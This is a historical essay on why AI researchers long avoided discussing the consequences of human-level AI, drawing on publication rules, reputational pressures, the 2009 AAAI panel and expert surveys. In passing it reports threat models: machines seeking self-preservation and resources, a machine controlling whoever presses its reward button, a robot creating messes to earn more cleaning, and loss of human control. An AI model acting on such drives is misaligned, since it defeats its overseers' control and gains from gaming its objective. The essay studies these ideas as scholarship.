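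The rule let researchers discuss long-term consequences as freely as near-term ones, so it also removed the publishing obstacle to discussing human-level AI. Yet machines far below human level can be biased and can affect privacy, jobs and the environment. Nanayakkara and colleagues identified themes and did not count references to human-level AI, so a few statements that raised it could easily have been grouped under a theme such as jobs. The themes therefore suggest that few statements discussed long-term consequences, but they don't give a reliable share.

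If mentions of human-level machines were uncommon, publication rules cannot be the whole explanation. Many authors may have thought such machines too remote to mention, or feared that a reviewer would laugh. But the wording of the rule suggests a more ordinary reason. Authors were asked about the effects of their own work, and one paper's contribution to human-level AI is usually tiny and impossible to estimate. Two thousand authors can each correctly say that their paper makes no difference to the outcome, even if their papers together make a large one, so a rule applied to one paper at a time is badly suited to a consequence of the whole field's progress.

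In 2021, after one year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist. One item was whether the authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Hecht and colleagues had expected some authors to write standard phrases that would fit any paper in their area, and had argued that even these would be better than nothing. The checklist required even less, since authors could answer yes, no or not applicable.

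### Before the contests, and in laboratories that wanted AGI

The DARPA contests began in 1987, so they cannot explain why Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky seldom discussed the dangers of human-level machines in the 1960s, or why the researchers at Lake Como put the subject off in 1972. Earlier benchmarks don't explain it either. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says that benchmarks first appeared in the late 1950s, saw some use in the 1960s and went dormant in the 1970s. If they were the main cause, researchers should have written freely about the consequences of human-level machines in the 1970s.

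In the 1970s, before benchmarks became common, researchers did discuss consequences to some extent. They did so at the Lake Como meeting, in the quarrel over Joseph Weizenbaum's book, and in a conference paper by Firschein and his colleagues that would have been of no use to a reviewer who expected a better score. But one decade is thin evidence, and most of the discussion took place in letters, book reviews and a private meeting. We would need a count like Birhane's for the technical papers of the 1960s and 1970s to know whether benchmarks made authors leave out consequences or only gave them another reason to keep leaving them out.

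Edward Feigenbaum's recollection of the early 1970s suggests that the habit predates the first speech contest by more than ten years. He said that when DARPA had to show that its projects were relevant to the military, researchers wrote such poor justifications that the agency's staff took over the job. The staff attached their own text to the proposals, and the Stanford researchers never saw it. These researchers did not have to explain what their work was for, even to their funder.

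The explanation also doesn't fit the laboratories that set out to build AGI, which relied heavily on benchmarks but whose leaders spoke publicly about the dangers of human-level machines. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, became known partly for comparing a program's scores on 49 Atari video games with those of a human player. OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015, also relied on benchmarks. Koch and Peterson think that pursuing scores on commercial tasks has brought the field closer to its original goal than decades of free exploration did. A researcher who treated the score as the goal might never have needed to consider what would follow from human-level machines, but people at DeepMind and OpenAI treated a higher score as a step towards building them, and so had a reason to discuss what would happen if they succeeded.

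## 1993 to 2009: human-level AI as a risk to one's reputation

In the 1990s and 2000s most AI researchers worked on narrow problems, and a few who still wanted human-level AI complained that their colleagues had become embarrassed by it. Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher at MIT, said in 1991 that people in the field no longer talked about replicating the full power of human intelligence. Anyone who wrote about the consequences of achieving human-level AI could expect to look even less serious than someone trying to build it.

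### Nilsson's complaint

Nils Nilsson, who had written about AI and employment in 1984, spent much of this period trying to revive the goal of human-level AI. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) recalled that the field had begun by seeking programs with people's general problem-solving abilities, then shifted to "performance programs", which are very competent in one small area. He thought the field was about to return to general programs, but thirteen years later he was still waiting. In the slides for a Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) listed more than twenty technical tools that AI had produced and the fields that used them, from genomics to aeronautics. He then noted that little work was being done towards human-level AI and asked why.

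The slides leave the question open, but Nilsson gave two answers elsewhere. In a passage that Nick Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence*, Nilsson wrote that concern for respectability had had a "stultifying effect" on some researchers. They told him that AI had at last made solid progress and that they should not risk the field's reputation. He thought this led them to concentrate on programs that help people think and to neglect trying to mechanise human-level intelligence.

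Nilsson also gave an answer that was kinder to his colleagues. In *Routes to the Summit*, he compares AI researchers to mountaineers. When the climb became hard, some gave up on the summit and said it was nobler to use their gear to help people along the way. The gear then became so useful that more climbers left for "green valleys", by which he meant problems in biology, business and defence. These researchers left because other work was rewarding, and they may not have feared ridicule at all.

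Both answers may be true of different people. The remark about respectability is valuable because Nilsson was reporting what colleagues said to him, but he named none of them. He also wanted the goal revived, which gave him some reason to prefer an explanation that made the other side look timid.

Nilsson's best-known essay on the subject, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary jobs that machines could do acceptably. A machine passes the Turing test if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Nilsson's sample of jobs included roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, computer programmer and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these, and replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"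 Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the proposal at length.

A machine that passed the test could replace almost everyone who works for pay. The test therefore defines success by one of its consequences, and a researcher who accepted the test could hardly leave unemployment to other fields.

AAAI published Nilsson's essay in the 25th-anniversary issue of its magazine. In the same issue, *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) observed that critics of the Turing test were, paradoxically, asking for even broader and harder tests. The field's main society therefore did not forbid its members to discuss human-level AI. But Nilsson was a retired professor and a former president of the society, so he risked little by being thought eccentric.

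### Lenat and a new name for the old goal

Doug Lenat, who had spent decades building a large database of common-sense knowledge, published a retrospective called *The Voice of the Turtle* in the same magazine in 2008. He based it on a talk he had given two years earlier about what had happened to AI. He joked that his audience included formerly active researchers who had reformed, given up or redefined the problem. He then listed ten factors that had delayed human-level AI. Like Nilsson, he was asking why the field had not built it, rather than what would follow if it did.

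Lenat's own experience suggests that ambition could hurt a researcher's career. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, recalls that Lenat was his first doctoral adviser at Stanford in the early 1980s. Lenat was then working on Eurisko, a learning program that he intended to grow into an arbitrarily intelligent system. Russell says Lenat did not get tenure because his ideas were perhaps too ambitious for most academics, and because some people did not see enough rigour or clarity in his papers and experiments.

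Refusing someone tenure for weak papers is different from refusing it for wanting human-level AI. The two reasons are hard to separate in practice, because someone who tries to build an arbitrarily intelligent system is unlikely to have rigorous results within the few years before a tenure decision.

Other researchers responded by setting up their own community. Ben Goertzel organised a workshop near Washington in 2006, and he and Cassio Pennachin edited a collection of papers, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, suggested the name. The first AGI conference took place in Memphis in 2008. The founders said most AI research had become "narrow AI", meaning programs for single tasks. They doubted such programs would add up to general intelligence, and wanted a place for people working on the original problem.

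The new name gave these people somewhere to publish. It probably also made it easier for other AI researchers to treat the original goal, and whatever might follow from it, as the concern of a separate group with its own conference.

People outside the universities were quicker to move from the goal to its consequences. *Robo Habilis*, from a Californian institute that promotes emerging technologies, begins with a test in which a robot must make coffee in a house it has never seen, but soon turns to what would happen if machines did most jobs. It quotes the economist Robin Hanson's complaint that economists ignored the possibility of machines doing almost all work for less than a person needs to live on, while engineers relied on amateur economics.

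The Foresight Institute suggested building robots whose relative skills differ from people's. By the law of comparative advantage, people and machines could then both gain from trade even if the machines were better at everything. That is correct, but as Hanson pointed out, the law doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on.

### Recollections of ridicule

The most vivid accounts of ridicule come from people who later ran companies trying to build AGI. Legg told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on the "lunatic fringe". He also remembered a lot of eye-rolling at conferences when he helped found DeepMind in 2010. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, has told interviewers that academics reacted similarly. Sam Altman said on a podcast in 2023 that many people mocked OpenAI when it announced in 2015 that it would work on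 AGI. According to Altman, an eminent scientist at a large company's laboratory privately told reporters that the team was not very good and that talking about AGI was ridiculous.

All three were speaking years later, after their companies had become famous, and a founder looks better if experts once laughed at him. Their stories do agree with one another and with what Nilsson heard from colleagues who had no company to promote. But these anecdotes describe scorn for people who tried to build AGI or expected it soon, and none is about someone who was mocked for asking whether it would be dangerous.

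Legg's early career also suggests that the scorn had limits. He discussed the dangers in the last chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*. He received his doctorate in Switzerland in 2008 and then got a research post at University College London.

### A call to arms about deleted files

Some researchers in the field did write about how to keep machines from doing harm. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington presented *The First Law of Robotics* at AAAI's 1994 conference. The title comes from a rule by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, under which a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni called the paper a call to arms, and wanted safeguards in place before anyone released autonomous agents into the world.

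Weld and Etzioni used modest examples, such as a robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller in the middle of a busy highway, and a software agent that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. Norbert Wiener had described the same kind of literal obedience in 1960, and Weld and Etzioni tried to turn it into an engineering problem. They asked how to define harm, how an agent could avoid it without too much computation, what it should do when its goal conflicted with avoiding harm, and when it should stop people from harming themselves.

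They worked with planners, which are programs that receive a goal and a description of what each action changes, and then search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. They added two kinds of instruction:

- "Dont-disturb" forbids the agent to make a condition false if it was true at the start. If the condition C holds in the initial state W₀, it must also hold in every later state W₁, W₂ and so on up to the last state Wₙ.
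- "Restore" is weaker. C has to hold again only in Wₙ, when the agent has finished, and the agent may ignore it if the user's goal requires C to be false.

An agent therefore refuses an order that it can carry out only by breaking a dont-disturb instruction, but it will leave a mess if it has no other way to obey. It also doesn't have to repair existing damage. If anyone can already read one of a user's private files, the agent may leave it that way, but it must not expose another.

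Suppose the user forbids the agent to leave any existing file without a copy on either disk or tape, and then asks it to free up disk space. The agent considers deleting a paper that nobody has backed up. Before it adds that action to its plan, it checks the action against the instruction, finds a conflict and goes through four possible responses:

1. It can ignore the conflict if the harmful effect was already true at the start. Here it was not, because the file still exists.
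2. If the action does harm only under some condition, the agent can make sure the condition is false. Deleting a file removes it under all conditions, so this doesn't help.
3. It can change something else so that the instruction still holds, in this case by copying the file to tape first.
4. It can reject the action and look for another plan.

Each check is cheap. The time it takes grows with the number of effects the action has, multiplied by the length of the instruction.

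The method assumes that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world while it works, and that it can predict exactly what every action will do. Weld and Etzioni knew these assumptions were unrealistic, and called weakening them the most important problem still to solve. They were less confident about having an agent stop people from harming themselves. They guessed that users would find such an agent extremely annoying, and feared that it might spend all its time looking for dangers instead of working.

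Someone also has to list everything the agent must leave alone. This is feasible for files on a disk, but it would be much harder for the machine John McCarthy imagined in 1972, which learns to control the person who presses its reward button. Such a machine might find a method of control that nobody had thought to forbid.

Weld and Etzioni were able to write about harm while staying within respectable research. AAAI accepted the paper, and the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research helped fund the work. Etzioni had received his doctorate only three years earlier, so he had little seniority to protect him. They may have avoided embarrassment by keeping to existing technology, since they said the robot brain in Asimov's stories was not yet within reach. They also argued that the field needed safety to succeed, because society would otherwise reject autonomous agents.

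Few researchers seem to have answered the call to arms. Fifteen years later, an AAAI panel that included Etzioni still listed the behaviour of complex systems among the subjects needing more research. In a talk reported by I-Connect007's *Be Careful What You Tell Your Robot to Do, Expert Warns*, Weld was still asking how to tell a robot what counts as harm. He pointed out that a household robot told to clean up as much dirt as possible might start making messes so that it had more to clean.

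### The last pages of a textbook

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig included a section headed "What if we do succeed?" near the end of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which became the field's standard textbook. They recalled a David Lodge novel in which a character disconcerts a group of literary theorists by asking what would follow if they were right. They remarked that AI researchers could be just as confused if asked what would follow if they succeeded.

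Russell remembers his view in 1994 as fairly balanced. He thought the benefits could be enormous, but that success might also mean mass unemployment, and that people would obviously have trouble controlling systems smarter than themselves. He illustrates the difficulty by asking whether gorillas should be glad that their ancestors gave rise to humans, though he says the comparison is inexact because gorillas did not design humans. He admits that he did not then understand exactly why people would fail to keep control.

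A student who finished the book in 1995 would therefore have come across the question without finding a research problem to work on. Weld and Etzioni had offered one in 1994, but only for agents much less capable than people. Combining the question with their problem would have meant asking whether a list of forbidden effects could restrain a machine better than its designers at finding loopholes.

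The passage did no obvious damage to the book, which universities around the world adopted. The second edition, in 2003, went further, listing the end of the human race among the possible results of success. But these pages came at the end of a very long textbook, where a course could easily run out of time, and they did not lead many researchers to take up the subject. In 2017 Russell was still wondering why his colleagues did not ask the question.

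### Vinge, Kurzweil and the singularity

Readers outside the field were more likely to encounter the subject through Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, presented his 1993 essay on the singularity at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and published another version in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Kurzweil, an inventor, reached a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near: When Humans Transcend Biology* (2005).

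Kurzweil was willing to bet on his forecasts. In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor offered to bet $20,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil accepted (Nilsson, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, 2010).

Vinge and Kurzweil both took up I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, and Kurzweil combined it with predictions that people would merge with machines and live indefinitely. A scientist could accept Good's reasoning and reject the rest, but had to explain the difference to readers who had heard these ideas together. Researchers who had spent years overcoming the embarrassment of their predecessors' forecasts had good reason to avoid being associated with new ones.

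Critics did not always distinguish the two groups. *A.I. Gone Awry* (Kassan, 2006), published in *Skeptic* magazine, called the quest for artificial intelligence futile. In the introduction, the editor complained that "computer scientists and futurists" had been promising human-level AI for decades. By then most computer scientists had stopped making that promise, but critics could still blame them for it.

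Nilsson showed that a respected researcher could discuss the consequences of human-level AI without adopting Kurzweil's timetable. He expected the field to reach it sometime in the twenty-first century, and devoted about four pages near the end of his long history of AI to what might follow. He quoted a 1987 essay in which Jack Schwartz, the official who cut DARPA's AI budget, described a fear that dictators might rule through robot armies and need hardly any human support.

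Nilsson also summarised the work of Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher who argued that a machine with almost any goal would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both would help it reach the goal. Omohundro wanted designers to build in human values from the beginning. Nilsson called the concerns valid but thought building in human values would be hard, since people would first have to agree on what those values are, and disagreements about values often lead to wars.

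### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI said the panel was to consider "the nature and timing of potential AI successes", including the prospect of machines that matched or surpassed human intelligence. It was also to respond to concerns that people might lose control of such machines.

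The panel had 25 members, including the chairs. Among them were Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell, who were prominent in machine learning and robotics, as well as Margaret Boden and Etzioni. They talked by email and telephone for several months, and 19 of them then met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, on 21 and 22 February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, published an interim report that August. The three subgroups were as follows:

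| Chair | Subject in the panel's charge | Subject in the interim report | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| David McAllester | Pace, concerns, control, guidelines | Pace, concerns, control | Intelligence explosion, loss of control, public fears |
| Milind Tambe | Potentially disruptive advances: nature and timing | Shorter-term challenges | Privacy, cooperation between people and machines, criminal uses |
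| David Waltz | Ethical and legal challenges | Ethical and legal issues | Liability, weapons and medical decisions, machines that appear to have feelings |

The second subgroup's subject became considerably narrower. The subgroup's charge covered disruptive advances and when they might come, but the interim report discusses what researchers could usefully do in the near future and gives no estimate of when human-level AI might arrive.

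McAllester's subgroup dealt with the long-term dangers. Horvitz and Selman describe these as concerns that lay people had expressed and science fiction had popularised for decades. The description is odd, because Turing, Wiener and Good had published the same worry and McCarthy had put it in a letter. The panel knew about Good, but its charge mentioned him in the same paragraph as Vinge, popular films and Asimov's robot stories.

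After reviewing earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, the panel was "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". It doubted that an intelligence explosion or a singularity would occur, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. It did see value in more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, to minimise surprises. Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish its possible forms, to learn how likely and how dangerous each was.

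The subgroup also suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes," explaining why scientists were comfortable, and then directing attention to the benefits of AI and to shorter-term problems. But if the field still needed the proposed research to define an intelligence explosion and find out how likely it was, it was too early to assure the public that the likelihood was low. The interim report also doesn't set out the reasoning that scientists were supposed to give the public.

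The panel was more willing to prepare for a threat from criminals. It knew of no malicious use of AI, but it could imagine viruses that learned about their victims over long periods and then acted secretly. Even so, it recommended research on defences. It applied the same reasoning to loss of control to some extent when it called for research on verification, but it took that danger less seriously.

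The meeting was held at Asilomar, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Horvitz and Selman said they chose the site mainly because it was a fabulous place for a reflective meeting, but they also liked the symbolism and hoped to write a report as clear as the biologists'.

They stressed that the two situations were otherwise very different. The biologists had only recently learned to modify genetic material, the work was moving quickly, and they met during a moratorium on some of it. AI had made gradual progress, which its researchers openly called "somewhat disappointing". Some panellists thought the urgency in 2009 came from the public, citing a forthcoming film based on Kurzweil's book.

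About five years later Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, added a more practical difference. Recombinant DNA experiments posed an immediate risk to researchers and the population, and physical containment reduced that risk considerably. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but restricting the underlying technology would be much harder because self-driving cars also need autonomous systems. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, for instance by proving limits on their behaviour or using a separate program to monitor them.

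The attempt at reassurance started badly. On 25 July 2009, before the interim report appeared, the *New York Times* ran an article headlined *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, which is listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. Horvitz and Selman had called their report interim, but AAAI's page on the panel does not list a final one.

### Embarrassed or unconvinced?

Most of the panel's scepticism was probably sincere. The members were well-known scientists whom the president of their society had asked to discuss the subject, so they risked much less by voicing concern than a doctoral student would have. They also believed progress was slow, which gave them an ordinary reason for doubt. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who was not on the panel, had expressed a similar view in 2001, and he doesn't seem to have been hiding a worry.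 He said that making a system reasonably intelligent was so enormously difficult that making it friendly would be relatively easy, though he might have been wrong about that.

Selman likewise remembers a general feeling in 2009 that the subject needed careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action". By about 2014 a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, and he thought the main reason was that machines had finally begun to see and hear. One would expect this reaction from researchers who had doubted that human-level AI was near. Progress might also have made it easier to admit a concern they already had, although Selman describes a change in what researchers felt rather than in what they dared to say.

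The interim report also seems to have made the panel look more united than it was. When a correspondent asked McAllester whether anyone had yet explained to the public why the scientists were comfortable, he answered that many people had supported the wording. But he personally thought that nobody should dismiss the possibility of an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades, and he added that he was trying his hardest to make it happen. The chairman of the subgroup on control thus disagreed with its best-known conclusion. He hoped for the outcome and let the correspondent publish his reply, so he was not hiding fears about it.

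In a later radio interview, Horvitz said that there had been a mix of views and that he too had mixed feelings. He also said that expecting a virtual receptionist to lead to something that took over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 by itself.

A committee that reports an overall view will leave out some disagreement even if nobody is afraid to speak up. AAAI also tended to seek broad agreement. Grosz, a member of the panel, recalls that during her presidency in the mid-1990s the association wanted a path for AI that the widest possible range of researchers would endorse. Such a process would have left out McAllester's opinion, however freely he expressed it.

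The panel's advice shows concern for the field's reputation more clearly than its beliefs do. The panel wanted to calm the public before anyone had done the research that some of its members considered necessary. Selman also recalls that the warnings came from outside AI and seemed "too alarmist", which suggests that researchers judged the argument partly by who made it. The interim report gives no count of how likely members thought an intelligence explosion was, or of whether they would say so in public. An anonymous vote on both questions would have helped to separate disbelief from embarrassment.

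## 2006 to 2016: surveys of how remote success seemed

Several other groups polled AI researchers between 2006 and 2016 about when human-level AI would arrive, and some also asked whether the result would be good or bad. Whether or not the forecasts prove right, they show what researchers believed at the time. If researchers ignored the consequences because success seemed remote, most of them should have given distant dates, and those who gave early dates should have been the most willing to discuss what would follow.

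### The Dartmouth anniversary poll

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to mark fifty years since the summer project that launched the field. The audience voted on questions including how soon machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom (2016) obtained results from the organisers and printed them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Of the 123 people who voted on this question, 50 said it would take more than fifty years and 50 said it would never happen. Only nine expected it within 25 years.

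This fits the remoteness explanation well, since people who think a machine is impossible have no reason to study what it would do. But the same audience was more optimistic about a different question, which asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of 89 voters, 44 said within fifty years and only 19 said never.

Understanding how to build something comes before building it, so somewhat earlier dates make sense. The fall in the share who said "never", from 41 to 21 per cent, is harder to explain. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* repeats Luke Muehlhauser's suggestion that some voters took "every other aspect" to include consciousness. He also thought many of them were probably college students. Müller, who was there, describes a more senior audience that included all the living participants of the 1956 meeting.

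### AGI enthusiasts and highly cited researchers

In March 2009, a month after the AAAI panel met at Asilomar, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at the second AGI conference (*How long until human-level AI?*, 2011). Nearly all were doing AI research, and six were doctoral students. The median respondent gave an even chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2040. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* points out that people who attend such conferences are probably unusually optimistic about dates.

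Baum and the Goertzels asked their 21 respondents how likely the first machine to pass the test was to be bad for humanity if an open-source project, the American military or a private company built it. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary of the survey, reported that four of them put the chance above 60 per cent in all three cases. Some respondents worried more about the machine itself, and others about the people who would control it.

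Müller and Bostrom polled a wider range of people in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could carry out most professions at least as well as an ordinary person, and asked by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that it existed. They then asked respondents to assume that such a machine would exist at some point, and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The table gives the median year for a 50 per cent chance and the mean probabilities of the outcomes.

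| Group | Replies | Even chance by | Good or extremely good | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 41% | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI and its risks | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 53% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 61% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 60% | 13% | 8% |
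| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 52% | 13% | 18% |

The gap between the two groups' dates seems too small for remoteness to explain why people at AGI conferences discussed the consequences of success much more than the field's leading authors did. Their median dates are only ten years apart, and their mean dates, 2073 and 2072, are almost identical. They differed much more about the danger, since the AGI group thought an existential catastrophe three times as likely. The two philosophers had organised or hosted the AGI meetings, one of which was about risk, so worried people were probably more likely to attend.

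The most cited authors' answers need some caution, because 71 of the 100 did not reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of the field who had spoken at the philosophy conference, refused to answer the questionnaire, calling it biased and a waste of time. If other sceptics also refused, the survey's dates are too early. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether they had. Still, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed these surveys, considered the poll of the most cited authors the only one free of the main problems it had found, such as choosing experts by their attendance at a particular conference.

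### Machine-learning authors in 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues tried to survey ordinary researchers. In May and June 2016 they invited everyone who had published at the 2015 NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML conferences, without mentioning the survey's subject. Of the 1,634 people invited, 352 replied, or 21 per cent. Those who replied had spent about nine years in the field, compared with about eleven for those who did not, but seniority made no clear difference to the dates people predicted.

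The survey used the strict definition that Critch and Krueger reproduce, under which machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, respondents gave this a 50 per cent chance within 45 years and a 10 per cent chance within nine. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it in 30 years, compared with 74 for those who had been undergraduates in North America. If researchers seldom discussed the consequences because they thought such machines were far off, the first group should have written far more about them than the second, but the survey did not cover what respondents had written.

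The wording of the question made an even larger difference. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the average answer was 122 years. This is inconsistent with the other answer, because a machine that can do every task can do every job. These respondents had first considered particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, which may have reminded them how much work remained. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports a similar effect within the question about tasks. People asked when the chance would reach 50 per cent typically said 40 years, while people asked for the chance within 40 years typically said 30 per cent.

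Answers this unstable suggest that many researchers had no settled date in mind. A general feeling that success was far away may still have kept them from thinking about the consequences. But few can have put the subject off because of a carefully estimated date.

Respondents' median probabilities for good and extremely good outcomes added up to 45 per cent, and their median for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent. Grace and colleagues also showed respondents an argument by Stuart Russell that a capable machine may pursue a badly specified objective and seek resources to achieve it. Seventy per cent said this pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. However, 63 per cent said that working on it at that time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and about 8 per cent said it was more valuable.

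If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them thought the problem was important but that working on it now was less valuable than other work. This is very close to deferral and resembles what McCarthy told Michie in 1972. Dismissal was less common. Eleven per cent said the problem was not real, and 19 per cent said it was not important.

Survey respondents could also say what they thought was wrong with public concern about AI, and 74 did. Thirteen said that worried people underestimated how far away AGI was at the current rate of progress, and nine said much the same about general, open-ended tasks. Seven complained about the influence of fiction. Only five gave a version of Arthur Samuel's objection, that people wrongly expect AI to go outside its programming.

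### Alexander Kruel's interviews

Kruel emailed questions to researchers in order to find out how aware they were of risks from AI, and to make them more aware. According to AI Impacts, he interviewed 37 experts, starting in 2011 and probably finishing in 2012. He asked for dates and probabilities as the pollsters did, but people could also give their reasons, and four early replies show how differently they reasoned:

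- Nils Nilsson replaced "human-level" with the ability to do about 80 per cent of human jobs, and gave this an even chance by 2050. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at only 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000. He nevertheless wanted work on making AI safe to begin at once, with a little more money than it had, and to grow as AGI came closer.
- David Plaisted, of the University of North Carolina, had wondered about these questions for a long time and was surprised that other people were not more concerned. But AI's problems seemed so difficult that he was not worried himself, and he expected people to take precautions.
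- Hector Levesque, who worked on how to represent knowledge in computers, had no idea when human-level AI would arrive. He considered the danger low because he thought climate change or microbes much more likely to destroy humanity.
- Peter Bentley, of University College London, found the discussion a little silly. He thought researchers were a long way from making something as clever as a frog, and that any disaster would come from people relying too much on a stupid machine.

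Plaisted's reply clearly fits the remoteness explanation, and Bentley's partly supports it. Levesque compared AI with other dangers, which he could do without believing it was far off. Nilsson gave the earliest definite date and a tiny probability of extinction, yet he wanted more research because he thought it should grow along with the technology. These four replies show that a researcher's date did not determine what he thought should be done, but they are too few to show how common each kind of reasoning was.

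### How to read "more than 25 years"

In March 2016 AAAI sent a single question to 193 of its fellows, members honoured for sustained contributions to AI, on behalf of Oren Etzioni. He had co-written the 1994 paper on a first law of robotics and served on the 2009 panel, and by 2016 he ran the Allen Institute for AI. The question defined superintelligence, in Nick Bostrom's words, as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 fellows replied, or 41 per cent:

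| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review*, under the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so counted more than nine in ten fellows as seeing no threat.

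One of those fellows was Russell, who had answered "more than 25 years" and did consider AI a threat. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale and a co-author of the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had asked only about timing but had drawn a conclusion about danger. They pointed out that his figures could equally have supported the headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They added that, by his logic, people should also ignore catastrophic risks from climate change.

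Dafoe and Russell were right about what the answer means. Someone who ticks "more than 25 years" may expect superintelligence in 2045 or in the year 3000, and may think it safe or deadly. The most cited authors in the earlier poll would mostly have ticked the same box, because they gave human-level machines an even chance of arriving by 2050 and superintelligence an even chance of following within thirty years. Yet according to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of them saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machines would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

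Etzioni's mistake is still useful evidence. Although he was a prominent researcher who had called for safeguards on software agents in 1994, he thought it natural to treat an event more than 25 years away as nothing to worry about. Other researchers may well have made the same assumption without writing it down.

His article also quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni apologised to Bostrom for printing the remark, though he still disagreed with Dafoe and Russell on many details. The fellow's scorn was for someone who had warned about human-level machines, unlike the scorn that founders of AGI companies remembered for people who tried to build them. One remark does not show that the attitude was common, but a younger researcher who read it would have learned that at least one senior researcher held it.

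### Multiplying the figures

The most cited authors' answers allow a rough calculation of how much remoteness reduces the danger. They gave a 50 per cent chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2050, and an 8 per cent chance that such a machine, whenever it came, would lead to an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives

0.50 × 0.08 = 0.04,

or one chance in 25 that people would build the machine by 2050 and that it would eventually lead to catastrophe. The catastrophe itself might come later. The calculation assumes that an early machine is as dangerous as a late one, it combines a median date with a mean probability, and it rests on 29 people. The 2016 survey gives smaller results, depending on which question one uses:

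| Respondents and question | Chance of arrival | Chance of extremely bad outcome | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cited authors, most professions | 50% by 2050 | 8% | 4% |
| Machine-learning authors, every task | 50% within 45 years | 5% | 2.5% |
| Machine-learning authors, every job | 3% within 50 years | 5% | 0.15% |

The last row uses the survey's most pessimistic forecast of progress, which is the median answer from people asked for the chance that machines could do every job within fifty years. Even with this forecast, the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction is about one in 670. People pay to prevent much smaller disasters that are less likely than this. A later date also only postpones much of the danger, because a machine not built by 2050 may be built by 2080.

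For someone who accepts these probabilities, therefore, remoteness alone cannot justify doing no work at all. A researcher who rejects them and thinks a catastrophe is practically impossible has a good reason to ignore it, but the reason is that the machines are safe, which would be just as good a reason if they were coming next year.

### Why waiting can be rational

The multiplication measures the size of the risk, but not how much early work could reduce it. As in 1972, researchers did not know what kind of machine people would build, so early safeguards might not fit it.

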